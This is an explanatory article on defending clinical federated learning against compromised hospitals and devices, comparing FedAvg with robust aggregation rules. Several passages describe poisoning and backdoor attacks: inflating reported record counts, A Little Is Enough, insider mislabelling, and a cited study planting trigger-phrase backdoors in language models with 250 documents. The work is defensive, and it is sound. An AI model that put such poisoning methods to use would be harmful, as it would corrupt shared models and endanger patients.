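# Federated learning in clinical AI: protecting a shared model against compromised hospitals and devices

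## How hospitals train a shared model, and how one compromised node affects it

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay in many separate places. Each participant trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a central server only the resulting changes to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The server combines these changes and returns an improved model to every participant. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google (2016) introduced the name in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They wanted to train models on the photographs and typed text on people's phones without uploading either.

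Federated learning appeals to hospitals because a single hospital often has too few patients to train a reliable model, especially for rare diseases, and privacy law makes pooling records slow or impossible. Even California, the US state with the most cancer cases, has only about a tenth of the country's new cancer patients, according to *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* (Ellrott, Malladi and colleagues, 2026). Some health networks already use federated learning. *Federated learning's uncomfortable truth* (2026) describes one that joined nine institutions in five Nordic and Baltic countries to train language models on health records.

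A federation is the group of sites that train one model together, along with the server that coordinates them. A node is a participating hospital or device, and an update is what it sends to the server. In each round, the server sends out the model, the nodes train it locally, and the server collects and combines their updates. The aggregation rule is the formula for combining updates, and it largely determines how much damage a hacked, sabotaged or faulty node can do.

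### One round of FedAvg

The standard aggregation rule is FedAvg, short for federated averaging, which McMahan and colleagues introduced in the same paper. It remains the baseline in biomedical work, according to the scoping review *Safeguarding biomedical AI* (2026). A round goes like this:

1. The server sends the current parameters, $w_t$, to the nodes.
2. Each node $k$ divides its $n_k$ records into batches of size $B$. It works through the batches one at a time and adjusts the parameters after each to reduce the model's error. It makes $E$ passes over its records in all.
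3. The node sends its new parameters, $w_{t+1}^k$, to the server.
4. The server takes a weighted average of what it receives. The result is the new shared model, and the next round starts from it.

The average in the last step is

$$w_{t+1} = \frac{n_1 w_{t+1}^1 + n_2 w_{t+1}^2 + \dots + n_K w_{t+1}^K}{n}$$

where $t$ is the number of the round, $K$ is the number of nodes and $n$ is the number of records they hold between them. The fraction $n_k/n$ is node $k$'s weight, so a hospital with a third of the records has a third of the influence. Because the weights add up to one, the server gets the same answer if each node sends only its update, the difference $w_{t+1}^k - w_t$, and the server adds the weighted average of the updates to the old model. When a federation has too many nodes to involve at once, the server picks a random fraction $C$ of them for each round and averages over those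 alone. A handful of hospitals would normally all take part.

Nodes make repeated local passes to reduce communication. In the experiments of McMahan and colleagues, FedAvg needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than a method in which nodes report after every training step. It is not obvious that averaging separately trained networks should work, and in the same paper they ran a small test with two networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, each on its own 600 images. The average was a bad model when the networks had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same parameters, it did better on the full training set than either network alone. FedAvg depends on this common starting point, so every node receives the same model at the start of each round.

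McMahan and colleagues put clients that "never respond or send corrupted updates" outside the scope of their work, so FedAvg came with no defence against them.

In *Nationwide federated learning for histopathology*, Babendererde, Lemke and colleagues (2026) used FedAvg to train models that outline tumour tissue on microscope slides. The nodes were machines at the German university hospitals of Cologne, Essen and Leipzig, and the server was in Darmstadt. Training took almost 14 hours on a breast cancer dataset and 2.5 hours on a smaller colorectal one, and one hospital's unstable Wi-Fi delayed the others. The training ran over a real network, but the slides came from public datasets rather than the hospitals' own archives.

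### A few hospitals or many devices

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes cross-silo federated learning (between organisations) from cross-device federated learning. The typical features it lists for each differ on almost every point that matters for security.

| | Federation of hospitals | Federation of devices |
|---|---|---|
| Number of nodes | 2 to 100 | Up to 10 billion |
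| Availability | Almost always online | A fraction online at any time; 5% or more drop out during a round |
| Participation | Most nodes, every round | Probably once per training task |
| Identity | The server can address each node by name | The server does not use identifiers |

Their figures for devices come from phone networks. Medical devices would probably fall between the two columns. A manufacturer with ten thousand home heart monitors has far fewer nodes than a phone company and knows each unit by its serial number, but the monitors still go offline when patients unplug them. They also have little computing power to spare. *Secure healthcare data management using federated learning, blockchain, and explainable artificial intelligence* (Bhardwaj and Sumangali, 2026) lists this among the obstacles to training on such equipment. Single rooms can also be nodes, and *Trustworthy intelligent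 rooms* (2026) describes FedAvg with sensor-equipped hospital rooms as participants.

Avent and colleagues write that an attacker who controls one node may be insignificant among devices but could have an enormous impact among organisations. One reason is that one of five equal hospitals supplies 20% of the average, while one of a thousand equal devices supplies 0.1%. The other is that a hospital takes part in many rounds, so an attacker there can watch how the shared model responds and adjust the attack, whereas a phone may take part only once.

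### Honest differences between nodes

Hospitals differ in their patients, their scanners, how they label cases and how much data they have. The general term for these honest differences is heterogeneity. Technical papers usually describe the data as non-IID, meaning not independent and identically distributed.

Jackson, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Learning Performance Depends on Site Variation in Global HIV Data Consortia*, simulated a federation with the records of 22,234 people who had started HIV treatment at six sites in Latin America and the Caribbean. Women made up 59% of the patients in Haiti but only 8% in Mexico. Within a year of starting treatment, 4.7% of the Haitian patients had died, compared with 2.2% of the Mexican patients. The sites also differed greatly in size. Haiti had 13,456 patients, which gives it about 61% of the weight under FedAvg, while the smaller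 of two Honduran sites had 283, which gives it 1.3%.

Federation still helped overall. The researchers scored each model by AUC, the chance that it assigns a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For predicting death within a year, FedAvg reached 0.757, compared with 0.747 for models that each site trained alone and 0.762 for a model trained on pooled records. Haiti, which had plenty of its own data and an epidemic unlike its neighbours', gained almost nothing. The team then divided the Brazilian records into artificial sites and made them increasingly different. FedAvg got steadily worse, and when the sites differed most, a site did better training alone.

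The German slides are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. On the colorectal dataset, Leipzig trained on slides from Munich, while Cologne and Essen trained on slides from Cologne. Leipzig had the lowest score for overlap with the correct outline (the Dice score, from 0 to 1), at 0.691, and Babendererde and colleagues suggest the different source as a possible explanation. But the gap between Cologne (0.822) and Essen (0.748) was wider than the gap between Essen and Leipzig, even though Cologne and Essen trained on slides from the same city. With twelve training cases in total, much of the variation could be due to chance.

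Heterogeneity complicates security because an unusual update may be legitimate. Haiti's updates would differ from the others for sound epidemiological reasons. But *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya et al., 2025) warns that attackers can exploit the skew in local updates to manipulate the shared model.

### Poisoning, backdoors and innocent faults

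Data poisoning means corrupting a node's training data. The node still computes its update correctly, but the bad records make the update harmful. An attacker who can edit records or labels but cannot touch the training software is limited to data poisoning. Model poisoning means altering the update itself before it reaches the server, which requires control of the node's software or its connection. Because corrupted data always lead to an altered update, Avent and colleagues treat data poisoning as a special case of model poisoning. They conjecture that model poisoning is strictly more powerful, but knew of no proof.

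A Byzantine node is one that may send anything. The term comes from distributed computing and describes a worst case, so it covers both malfunctioning and malicious nodes. A defence that works against Byzantine nodes also works against poisoned data and broken equipment, provided the number of bad nodes stays within the defence's limit.

Attacks also differ in their effect. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) defines an untargeted attack as one that lowers the model's overall performance or stops training from converging, and a targeted attack as one that spoils a single task while leaving the others alone. Staff are likely to notice a general failure, but they may not notice when a model that reads hundreds of scans correctly always misses one uncommon tumour.

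A backdoor is a targeted attack that is even harder to notice, because the planted behaviour appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger, such as a small mark in the corner of an image. The model performs normally on all other images, so a good score on ordinary test cases is weak evidence that no backdoor is present. Researchers measure backdoors by the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's answer. In *Secure yet fragile* (2026), a study of federated models for medical images, the rate under FedAvg reached 99.93% on one dataset and 100% on another. Those are the highest figures from standard benchmark collections, and rates in a working hospital network could be quite different, but they show that plain averaging can leave a backdoor almost intact.

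Many bad updates will have no attacker behind them:

- **Wrong units.** A laboratory system switches its glucose results from milligrams per decilitre to millimoles per litre, and every value falls by a factor of about 18.
- **A miscalibrated scanner.** All of a hospital's CT images come out slightly too dense, and the local copy of the model adapts to the error.
- **Swapped labels.** An export script reverses the codes for "disease" and "no disease", and the node trains towards the opposite of the truth.

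Avent and colleagues expect accidental faults to be less damaging than attacks in general, but possibly more common. They are also hard to find, because nobody at the server is allowed to look at the sites' data. In an ordinary project, an engineer could open the data and see that someone had inverted the pixels. Even when no site makes a mistake, Ellrott and colleagues note that batch effects, the systematic differences that come from how each site collects and measures its data, can harm a shared model much as poisoning does. FedAvg averages a sabotaged update in the same way as one trained on mislabelled data.

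### What stays local and what spreads

Keeping records local limits how many patients' records a single break-in can expose. An intruder who breaks into a pooled database can reach every patient's records. In a federation like the HIV network, an intruder at the Mexican site would find 1,424 people's records instead of 22,234. An intruder in Haiti would still find more than half of the total, so the protection depends on how evenly the records are spread across sites. Model updates can also reveal something about the records behind them, though encrypting the updates can reduce this leak. According to *The limits of privacy enhancement in healthcare federated learning* (2026), people who call federated learning privacy-enhancing usually mean this smaller exposure of individual records.

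A bad update from one compromised node damages the model at every hospital, without an intruder having to break into the others. The server averages the update into the shared model and sends that model to every node, where it becomes the starting point for the next round of training. Honest nodes partly correct the parameters as they train on good data, but if the compromised node is still taking part, it shifts them again in every round.

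Raggio, Bucher and colleagues (2026), in *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation*, measured the effect of one compromised centre on a model that converts brain MRI scans into synthetic CT scans for planning radiotherapy. Four centres trained the model and a fifth only tested it. With clean data, the average error at the five centres was between 69 and 119 Hounsfield units, the scale of CT density. The researchers then replaced the training images of the largest centre, which had 29 patients, with noise. Under FedAvg, the error rose to between 740 and 790 units at the other three training centres, and from 107 to 787 at the test-only centre. When they instead replaced the images of a centre with 15 patients, errors elsewhere were about 190 to 215 units. The researchers attribute the difference to the amount of data each centre supplied.

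Any hospital would spot pure noise in the output. When the researchers mixed in only 10% noise, the errors stayed mostly close to the clean baseline, and Raggio and colleagues suggest that corruption this mild may be impossible to distinguish from natural differences between centres. A federation of four is also very small. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (2026) describes a larger, hypothetical case in which one compromised institution among 20 to 50 causes all of them to misclassify rare cancers.

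### Five hospitals and one parameter

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose five hospitals train a single parameter and hold equal amounts of data, so each has a weight of one fifth. Four honest hospitals send updates of 0.10, 0.12, 0.08 and 0.11. These differ a little, as they would between real hospitals, but all four would raise the parameter by about 0.1. Their mean is 0.1025.

The fifth hospital is compromised and sends −1.50. The server computes

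$$\frac{0.10 + 0.12 + 0.08 + 0.11 - 1.50}{5} = \frac{-1.09}{5} = -0.218$$

Four of the five hospitals had evidence that the parameter should go up, but it now goes down by about twice as much as it should have risen. If it was 0.50 before the round, it should have increased to 0.6025, but all five hospitals receive a value of 0.282 instead.

The formula doesn't limit the harm, because it adds one fifth of whatever the compromised hospital sends. Had that hospital sent −15, the average would have been −2.918, and with −150 it would have been −29.918. The honest updates together add only 0.082, so they have little effect on results that large.

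Adding more hospitals would dilute the bad value's effect but not cap it. With 99 honest hospitals averaging 0.1025 and one sending −1.50, the result is about 0.086, which is close to right, but a large enough bad value would still distort the average. A small weight, like the Honduran site's 1.3%, also dilutes a node's effect without capping it. A single bad device in a large federation therefore does little harm only if its updates are of roughly ordinary size, which plain FedAvg does not check.

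Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that if the server combines updates as a weighted sum with fixed non-zero weights, a single Byzantine node can set the total to any value and prevent training from ever converging. The proof also covers FedAvg, which weights updates by number of records. The server could set the bad node's weight to zero if it knew which node that was. Otherwise, it needs a rule that limits how far any single update can move the result.

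## Deciding which compromises to plan for

A threat model is a written statement of who might attack a system, what they could do to it, and what the defenders assume the attackers cannot do. A federation needs one before it picks an aggregation rule, because most rules that limit bad updates work only up to a certain number of bad nodes, and the federation has to decide how many to plan for.

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) describes an attacker by objective, knowledge and capability. A hospital federation should also write down who the attacker might be and how many nodes one event could compromise. Published research offers only partial guidance on these choices. *SoK* (Chang, 2024) describes security research on healthcare AI as highly unbalanced in the threat models and clinical settings it covers. Chang also asked 106 healthcare practitioners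 how realistic the usual threat models are.

### Who could control a node

| Source of the problem | What could change | What the attacker would know | Nodes affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside intruder | Records, training software or updates, depending on how far the intruder gets | The shared model, if the intruder reaches the training machine | Usually one |
| Insider with routine access | Records and labels | Roughly what kind of model it is | Usually one |
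| Software supplier | Data exports, training software or the starting model | Potentially everything the software handles | Every customer in the federation |
| Faulty pipeline | Records, labels or units | Nothing, as there is no attacker | One, or every site running the same faulty version |

In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, published in January 2026, Abtahi and colleagues treat insiders as the main threat. These include radiology technicians, pathology staff, data analysts and research coordinators, who can add or alter records during their ordinary work. They cannot access the model's code or the training machines, so the threat is data poisoning, which firewalls do little to prevent.

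An outsider might not need to break in. Abtahi and colleagues describe a scenario in which an attacker recruits 200 to 500 people to visit clinics over 12 to 18 months and recite scripted medical histories, which note-taking software then enters into the records. They estimate that this would cost $20,000 to $200,000. They also give the scenario their lowest confidence rating and say it has no precedent, so a federation could reasonably record that it considered the scenario and decided not to plan for it.

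Suppliers deserve more attention, because one compromised supplier can affect many hospitals. Abtahi and colleagues cite the precedent of SolarWinds, a software company whose build process attackers compromised to reach thousands of its customers. Medical devices that take firmware updates over the internet have a similar weakness.

A supplier can also provide the model from which a federation starts training. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) planted a backdoor in a network that recognised US traffic signs, then retrained its final layers on clean images of Swedish signs. The retrained network correctly classified 74.9% of ordinary Swedish signs, but only 61.6% of signs carrying the trigger. The trigger lowered accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points in a network that started from a clean model.

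In a federation, a backdoor like this would be in the model before the first round, so every hospital could send honest updates and the aggregation rule would have no bad update to reject. Training the whole network might weaken the backdoor more than training only the final layers did in this experiment.

### What an attacker could see and change

Shejwalkar and colleagues classify attackers by whether they can see the shared model, whether they alter data or updates, and whether they act once before training or adapt as it proceeds. They consider two of the eight combinations realistic. One attacker corrupts data once, without seeing the model. The other takes over the node's software, sees the model whenever the server sends it, and adjusts its poisoned updates to match.

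Shejwalkar and colleagues rule out attackers who can see the current model but can alter only the training data, and part of their reasoning applies only to devices. An attacker would need to control a great many phones to keep seeing the current model, whereas one hospital is usually enough. A data scientist there might be able to read each new version and edit the local records, but not change the training software. That person could tailor bad records to the current model, so a hospital federation should plan for this kind of attack.

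An attacker could also change the number of records a node reports. FedAvg uses this number to set the node's weight, and the server often has no independent way to check it. Suppose four hospitals hold 1,000 records each. If a compromised one reports 9,000, its weight rises from 25% to 75%, because it now appears to hold 9,000 of 12,000 records. A federation can prevent this by fixing the weights in advance or capping them.

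### How many nodes could fall together

One compromised hospital is 25% of a four-hospital federation and 2% of a fifty-hospital one. These percentages assume that every site has the same amount of data, which was not true of the HIV network. A threat model should therefore state both how many nodes might be compromised and how much weight they could carry.

Adding hospitals reduces the influence of each one but makes it more likely that at least one is compromised. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each hospital has a 5% chance of compromise during a project, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of $n$ hospitals is compromised is

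$$1 - 0.95^{n}$$

which is about 19% for four hospitals and 92% for fifty. A large federation should therefore expect a bad node, while a small one may well never have one but would suffer more if it did.

The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that hospitals are compromised independently. Under that assumption, the chance that 15 or more of the 50 hospitals are compromised is less than one in 50 million. But if 15 of them use the same export software, and its supplier has a 1% chance of shipping a compromised version, the chance that all 15 are compromised together is at least 1%. Those hospitals supply 30% of the average. A federation can find such groups by listing each site's suppliers of scanners, record systems, export scripts and training software.

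For devices, the natural group is the firmware version, because ten thousand home heart monitors that install the same update can all go wrong at once. Shejwalkar and colleagues accept that an insider at the software's developer could more plausibly compromise a large share of devices than an attacker breaking into them one by one. They add that such an insider could probably control the server too, which puts the case outside the usual threat model. A manufacturer that runs both the monitors and the server would find it harder to justify excluding that case.

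### Whether a few hundred records are enough

Abtahi and colleagues reviewed 41 security studies published between 2019 and 2025. They conclude that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a healthcare model, typically with a success rate of 60% or more. They also conclude that the absolute number of poisoned samples matters, rather than their share of the dataset. In their example, one of 50 institutions adds 250 poisoned records to its 20,000 genuine ones. The poisoned records make up about 1.2% of that institution's data but only 0.025% of the whole collection.

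They apply this to a hypothetical case in which one compromised institution poisons a shared pathology classifier, causing it to misclassify rare cancers. They estimate that discovery would take more than a year, partly because privacy rules limit who can inspect each site's data and updates. They state plainly that the scenario, the delay and the harm to patients are projections. The paper ends by urging action "before theoretical vulnerabilities translate into documented clinical disasters", which suggests that they knew of no such disaster.

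The claim about absolute numbers has a stronger basis, but the main studies behind it used centrally trained models. The best evidence comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, by Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025). They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and planted documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

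The other originals give the claim less support:

- Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, showed that the percentage of poisoned data is a poor measure of an attack. They kept it at 1% while changing the size of the dataset, and success rates followed no consistent trend. That does not establish that the absolute number decides the outcome. When they trained image models from scratch with 250 or 500 poisoned images, the attacks succeeded between 0% and 44% of the time. These attacks had to work with barely visible changes to the images, which makes them harder than simple mislabelling.
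- Abtahi and colleagues cite a later version of *BadNets* for the claim that 200 to 400 samples suffice whether a dataset has 10,000 images or a million. In the 2017 version, Gu and colleagues used handwritten digits and a set of 8,612 traffic sign images. They varied the share of poisoned digits, and reported success with a share as low as 10%, which is thousands of images.
- For federated training of language models, Abtahi and colleagues report a success rate of at least 60% with 250 samples from one malicious participant. The only study they cite directly for this figure is Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, who trained their models centrally. The figure may come from one of the supplementary references that Abtahi and colleagues list for the table as a whole.

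Central results might still carry over to a federation. Suppose every node takes a single training step using all its records. If $F_k$ is the average error on node $k$'s records and $F$ is the average error on everyone's, then

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, \nabla F_k(w_t) = \nabla F(w_t)$$

where $\nabla$ marks the gradient, the direction in which the error rises fastest. The left side is what the server computes from the nodes, and the right side is what it would compute from a pooled dataset. In this special case, 250 bad records have exactly the same effect in either setting.

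Hospitals usually make many local steps between rounds, though, which gives the compromised hospital's model time to learn the backdoor thoroughly, but the server then averages it with models that have never seen the trigger. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor, which suggests that honest hospitals might wear it down. They also found that an attack needed more poisoned samples when those samples were packed densely into the same batches, as they might be at a single hospital. Neither result shows how many records an attacker inside a federation would need. Planning for a few hundred is sensible, as long as the threat model lists that number as an assumption.

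An attacker who controls the update itself does not depend on sample counts. Shejwalkar and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which updates were combined by plain averaging, and a single attacker made the federated model misclassify one chosen input every time.

### Why low compromise rates fit phones better than hospitals

Shejwalkar and colleagues argued in 2021 that researchers were testing federated learning against implausibly powerful attackers. Studies of untargeted attacks commonly assumed that 20% or more of the nodes were compromised. Google's phone keyboard had about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of them would control 250 million phones. Shejwalkar's team put the realistic limit at 0.1% of devices for an attacker who corrupts data and 0.01% for one who takes over the device's software.

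At those rates, untargeted attacks did limited damage. In a handwriting test with 34,000 simulated devices, accuracy under plain averaging fell by 2 to 10 percentage points (the paper's introduction and results section give different figures). With robust aggregation, it fell by 1 point or less.

The main reason is that the server samples devices. In this test it chose 50 of the 34,000 for each round. If three devices are compromised, which is about 0.01%, a given round includes one of them with a probability of roughly

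$$\frac{3 \times 50}{34{,}000} \approx 0.4\%$$

Over 500 rounds, compromised devices would send a bad update in about two, and honest devices would have the rest of the training to repair the damage. A compromised hospital would normally take part in all 500 rounds.

A small group also exceeds both limits with just one bad member. One bad hospital out of fifty is 2%, which is 20 times the higher limit of 0.1%. A federation would need 1,000 hospitals for one bad member to be 0.1% of it, and federations of organisations rarely have more than 100 members. Medical devices can come closer to the phone case if the fleet is large, the server samples from it, and the devices do not all fail together.

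Shejwalkar and colleagues considered hospitals and concluded that data poisoning has no effect on federations of organisations, even under plain averaging. But they tested 50 sites and assumed that a small percentage of the people supplying data to those sites were malicious. Even when they concentrated the malicious people in a few sites, honest sites far outnumbered bad ones. Raggio and colleagues, by contrast, used four training centres and found that replacing one centre's images with noise ruined the shared model for all of them.

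They did not test model poisoning by a hospital. They argued that it is unlikely because hospitals are bound by contract and run professionally maintained software, and because an attacker would have to keep access for much of the training, whereas ordinary data breaches are brief and only involve stealing information. The point about keeping access has some merit, since the German breast cancer model trained in under 14 hours and an intruder would need access at the right time. The rest of the argument is weaker. Ransomware gangs alter hospital systems by encrypting files to lock staff out. An insider or a supplier does not need to break in, and someone who poisons records can do it months before training starts.

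The reassurance from low compromise rates is also limited to untargeted attacks. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that changing labels can plant a backdoor even in a federation with strong defences, although the same method barely affects overall accuracy. Low compromise rates therefore offer little comfort to a hospital group worried that the model will miss one type of cancer.

### A threat model for eight hospitals

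Suppose eight hospitals with equal amounts of data want to train a model that finds tumours on pathology slides. Five of them export their slides with the same supplier's software. Their threat model might read:

1. **One hospital fully compromised.** The attacker sees the model in every round and can send any update. This could happen at any of the eight, and the hospital has 12.5% of the weight, which the server fixes in advance.
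2. **One insider who can edit records.** The insider adds up to 500 mislabelled slides over a year, and may be able to see the current model.
3. **A fault or backdoor in the shared export software.** It affects five hospitals at once, or 62.5% of the weight.
4. **Outside the model:** an attacker who controls the server, and a backdoor in the starting model. The federation names someone to check each of these separately.

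An aggregation rule can address the first item and perhaps the second. It cannot be expected to handle the third, because these defences assume that at most half of the nodes are bad. If five of eight hospitals send updates with the same error, the three correct updates look like outliers, and a rule that discards unusual updates may discard them. The federation would have to catch that failure before training, for instance by having each hospital compare a sample of exported slides with the originals.

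## Choosing an aggregation rule that limits any one node

A robust aggregation rule has to limit a bad node's influence while making good use of the honest nodes' updates. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) points out that a server that ignored every update would be immune to bad nodes but would learn nothing. The rule replaces the weighted average at the end of a FedAvg round, and the rest of the round can usually stay the same.

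Let $n$ be the number of nodes, $f$ the number of compromised nodes, $d$ the number of parameters in the model and $\Delta_k$ the update from node $k$. In the five-hospital example, the honest updates are 0.10, 0.12, 0.08 and 0.11, with a mean of 0.1025. The compromised hospital sends −1.50, which lowers the plain average of all five updates to −0.218.

### Capping the size of an update

Norm clipping shortens any update that is longer than a chosen limit $\tau$:

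$$\tilde{\Delta}_k = \Delta_k \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\|\Delta_k\|}\right)$$

$\|\Delta_k\|$ is the length of the update across all its parameters. The server shortens any update longer than $\tau$ to length $\tau$, keeping its direction, and then averages as usual. With $\tau = 0.15$, the attacker's −1.50 becomes −0.15 and the average is 0.052. This average has the right sign but is only half of what it should be. The attacker would get the same result by sending −150.

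Clipping does not fail at a fixed number of bad nodes. With equal weights, $f$ bad nodes can contribute at most $f\tau/n$ to the average, so the possible harm grows with each one. If the hospital that sent 0.11 were also compromised and sent −0.15, the five values would sum to zero and the parameter would not move. The server reads each update once, so computation time is proportional to $nd$. The limit $\tau$ is hard to choose because honest updates usually shrink as training settles, and a value that works in the first round can be too loose by the fiftieth.

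Centred clipping starts from a guess $v$ at the right answer, such as the previous round's result, and clips each update's distance from it:

$$v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} (\Delta_k - v)\,\min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\|\Delta_k - v\|}\right)$$

If the guess is 0.10 and the limit is 0.05, the result for the five hospitals is 0.092. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) cites a proof that this rule works with up to 10% bad nodes, so a federation needs at least ten hospitals for the proof to cover a single bad one. The right limit depends on how much honest updates vary, and the paper describes setting it automatically as an open question.

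### Taking the middle values

With the coordinate-wise median, the server sorts the values that the nodes sent for each parameter and takes the middle one, which is 0.10 for the five hospitals. The trimmed mean also works parameter by parameter, but it drops a fixed number of values at each end and averages the rest. Dropping one at each end leaves 0.08, 0.10 and 0.11, which average 0.097.

With these four honest values, the fifth hospital can only move the median between 0.10 and 0.11, whatever it sends. It can move the trimmed mean between 0.097 and 0.11. The median works as long as fewer than half of the nodes are compromised. To tolerate $f$ compromised nodes, the trimmed mean must drop at least $f$ values at each end, so it needs at least $2f+1$ nodes. Both are quick to compute. The time for the median grows in proportion to the number of nodes, and sorting the values for a trimmed mean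 takes only slightly longer.

Yin and colleagues worked out how much accuracy these rules give up. Suppose each node has $N$ records and a share $\alpha$ of the nodes is bad. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the error of the trimmed mean is then at most about

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{N}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{Nn}}$$

The median's rate has an extra term of $1/N$. For bowl-shaped error functions with a single lowest point, no method can beat the trimmed mean's rate. Both terms in that rate halve if every hospital has four times as many records, which is encouraging. But the proof assumes that all the records come from one distribution, as if every hospital saw the same mix of patients.

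Neither rule weights nodes by their number of records. This stops a compromised hospital from gaining influence by exaggerating its size, but in the HIV network it would give Haiti, with 61% of the patients, the same weight as a Honduran site with 1.3%. Weighting the median by records would instead let Haiti alone set every parameter, because a value with more than half of the weight is always the weighted median.

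### Krum and Multi-Krum

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed in the same paper as their proof about weighted sums, compares whole updates and keeps one of them:

1. The server measures the distance between every pair of updates.
2. For each update, it finds the $n-f-2$ nearest others and adds up the squared distances to them. The total is the update's score.
3. It applies the update with the lowest score and discards the rest.

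With five hospitals and one bad node, Krum scores each update by adding up the squared distances to its two nearest neighbours. The 0.11 update has a neighbour 0.01 away on each side, so its score is 0.0002. The −1.50 update scores about 5.06. Krum selects the 0.11 update because it has the lowest score.

Krum counts only each update's near neighbours, which prevents a form of collusion. If the server instead chose the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, some attackers could send extreme values to drag the group's centre away from the honest updates, and another could send that centre as its update and be chosen. Krum prevents this by leaving the extreme values out of the scores of updates far from them.

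To withstand $f$ bad nodes, Krum needs $n \ge 2f+3$ nodes in total, which means five for one bad node, seven for two and nine for three. At those sizes, at least one of the neighbours used to compute any score is honest. A federation of four hospitals, like the one in the study by Raggio and colleagues, is too small for Krum to withstand even one bad node.

The running time grows as $n^2(d + \log n)$. This is trivial for five hospitals, which have only ten pairs to compare, but ten thousand heart monitors have about 50 million. For a model with a million parameters, those comparisons would take about 50 trillion subtractions each round.

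Krum also discards most of the honest updates, because each round uses only one hospital's update. Multi-Krum averages several. In Blanchard and colleagues' version, the server runs Krum, sets the winner aside and repeats until it has $m$ updates. Their proof requires $n - m > 2f + 2$, so averaging two updates while withstanding one bad node takes seven hospitals. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that needs less computation because it scores the updates once and averages up to $n-f-2$ of the best. With five hospitals, it would average 0.11 with either 0.10 or 0.12, which tie for second place. Blanchard and colleagues had mentioned this shortcut but left open whether it is safe.

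The proof for Krum also assumes that honest updates are independent draws from one distribution, with noise that is small compared with the true direction of improvement. Near the end of training, little improvement remains, so the noise dominates and attackers can influence which update Krum selects.

### A subtle attacker and an unusual hospital

An update of −1.50 is easy to limit because it is so far from the others. An attacker could instead send 0.05, which could pass for a slightly cautious honest update. Even without an attacker, the fifth hospital could send −0.20 because its patients differ from those at the other hospitals.

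| | Attacker sends −1.50 | Attacker sends 0.05 | Honest hospital sends −0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the honest updates | 0.1025 | 0.1025 | 0.042 |
| Plain average | −0.218 | 0.092 | 0.042 |
| Clipping to 0.15 | 0.052 | 0.092 | 0.052 |
| Median | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.097 | 0.097 | 0.097 |
| Krum | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Clipping leaves the 0.05 unchanged, so the average is about 10% too low. The trimmed mean drops the 0.05, but also drops an honest 0.12. An error this small hardly matters in one round, but the attacker can push in the same direction every round. Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada (2025) explain in *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* that small pushes hidden within the normal variation between honest updates can add up until training fails, even under a robust rule. One such attack, A Little Is Enough, estimates the mean and spread of the honest updates and sends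 a value slightly to one side of the mean.

The usual remedy is momentum, in which each node sends a running average of its recent gradients. Random noise mostly cancels out, and a steady push from a compromised node becomes easier to limit. If nine tenths of the average carries over from one step to the next, the average covers roughly the last ten steps.

Momentum doesn't solve backdoors. These rules limit how far an update can move the model, and a backdoor may need only a small move in the right parameters. Karimireddy and colleagues studied overall accuracy and left backdoors as an open problem. The honest nodes' training settings can help. In *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, Lachnit and Karame (2025) tuned settings such as the learning rate, batch size and number of local passes. This tuning alone reduced how long one strong backdoor survived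 by up to 98.6% after the attack ended, and it lowered ordinary accuracy by 2.9 percentage points.

The last column of the table shows how these rules can harm an honest hospital. The correct result is 0.042, but the median, trimmed mean and Krum return exactly what they returned when the fifth hospital was malicious, effectively ignoring its patients' data. This could happen in every round, leaving the hospital with a model trained for other hospitals' patients. Clipping comes closest, at 0.052, because it shortens the unusual update without discarding it.

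Karimireddy and colleagues measured this effect on handwritten digits. They gave 20 honest nodes different digits and made some digits much rarer than others. In a separate test with 25 nodes, five attackers copied one honest node, which made that node's data look more typical than they were. No filter can detect these copies by their content, because they are identical to a genuine update. The table gives accuracy in percent. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates.

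| Rule | Rare digits, no attacker | Same, in buckets of two | Five copying attackers | Same, in buckets of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8 | 98.7 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 89.9 | 93.3 | 37.3 | 53.2 |
| Median | 80.4 | 95.6 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| Geometric median | 82.6 | 97.3 | 78.9 | 91.2 |
| Centred clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 91.5 | 92.6 |

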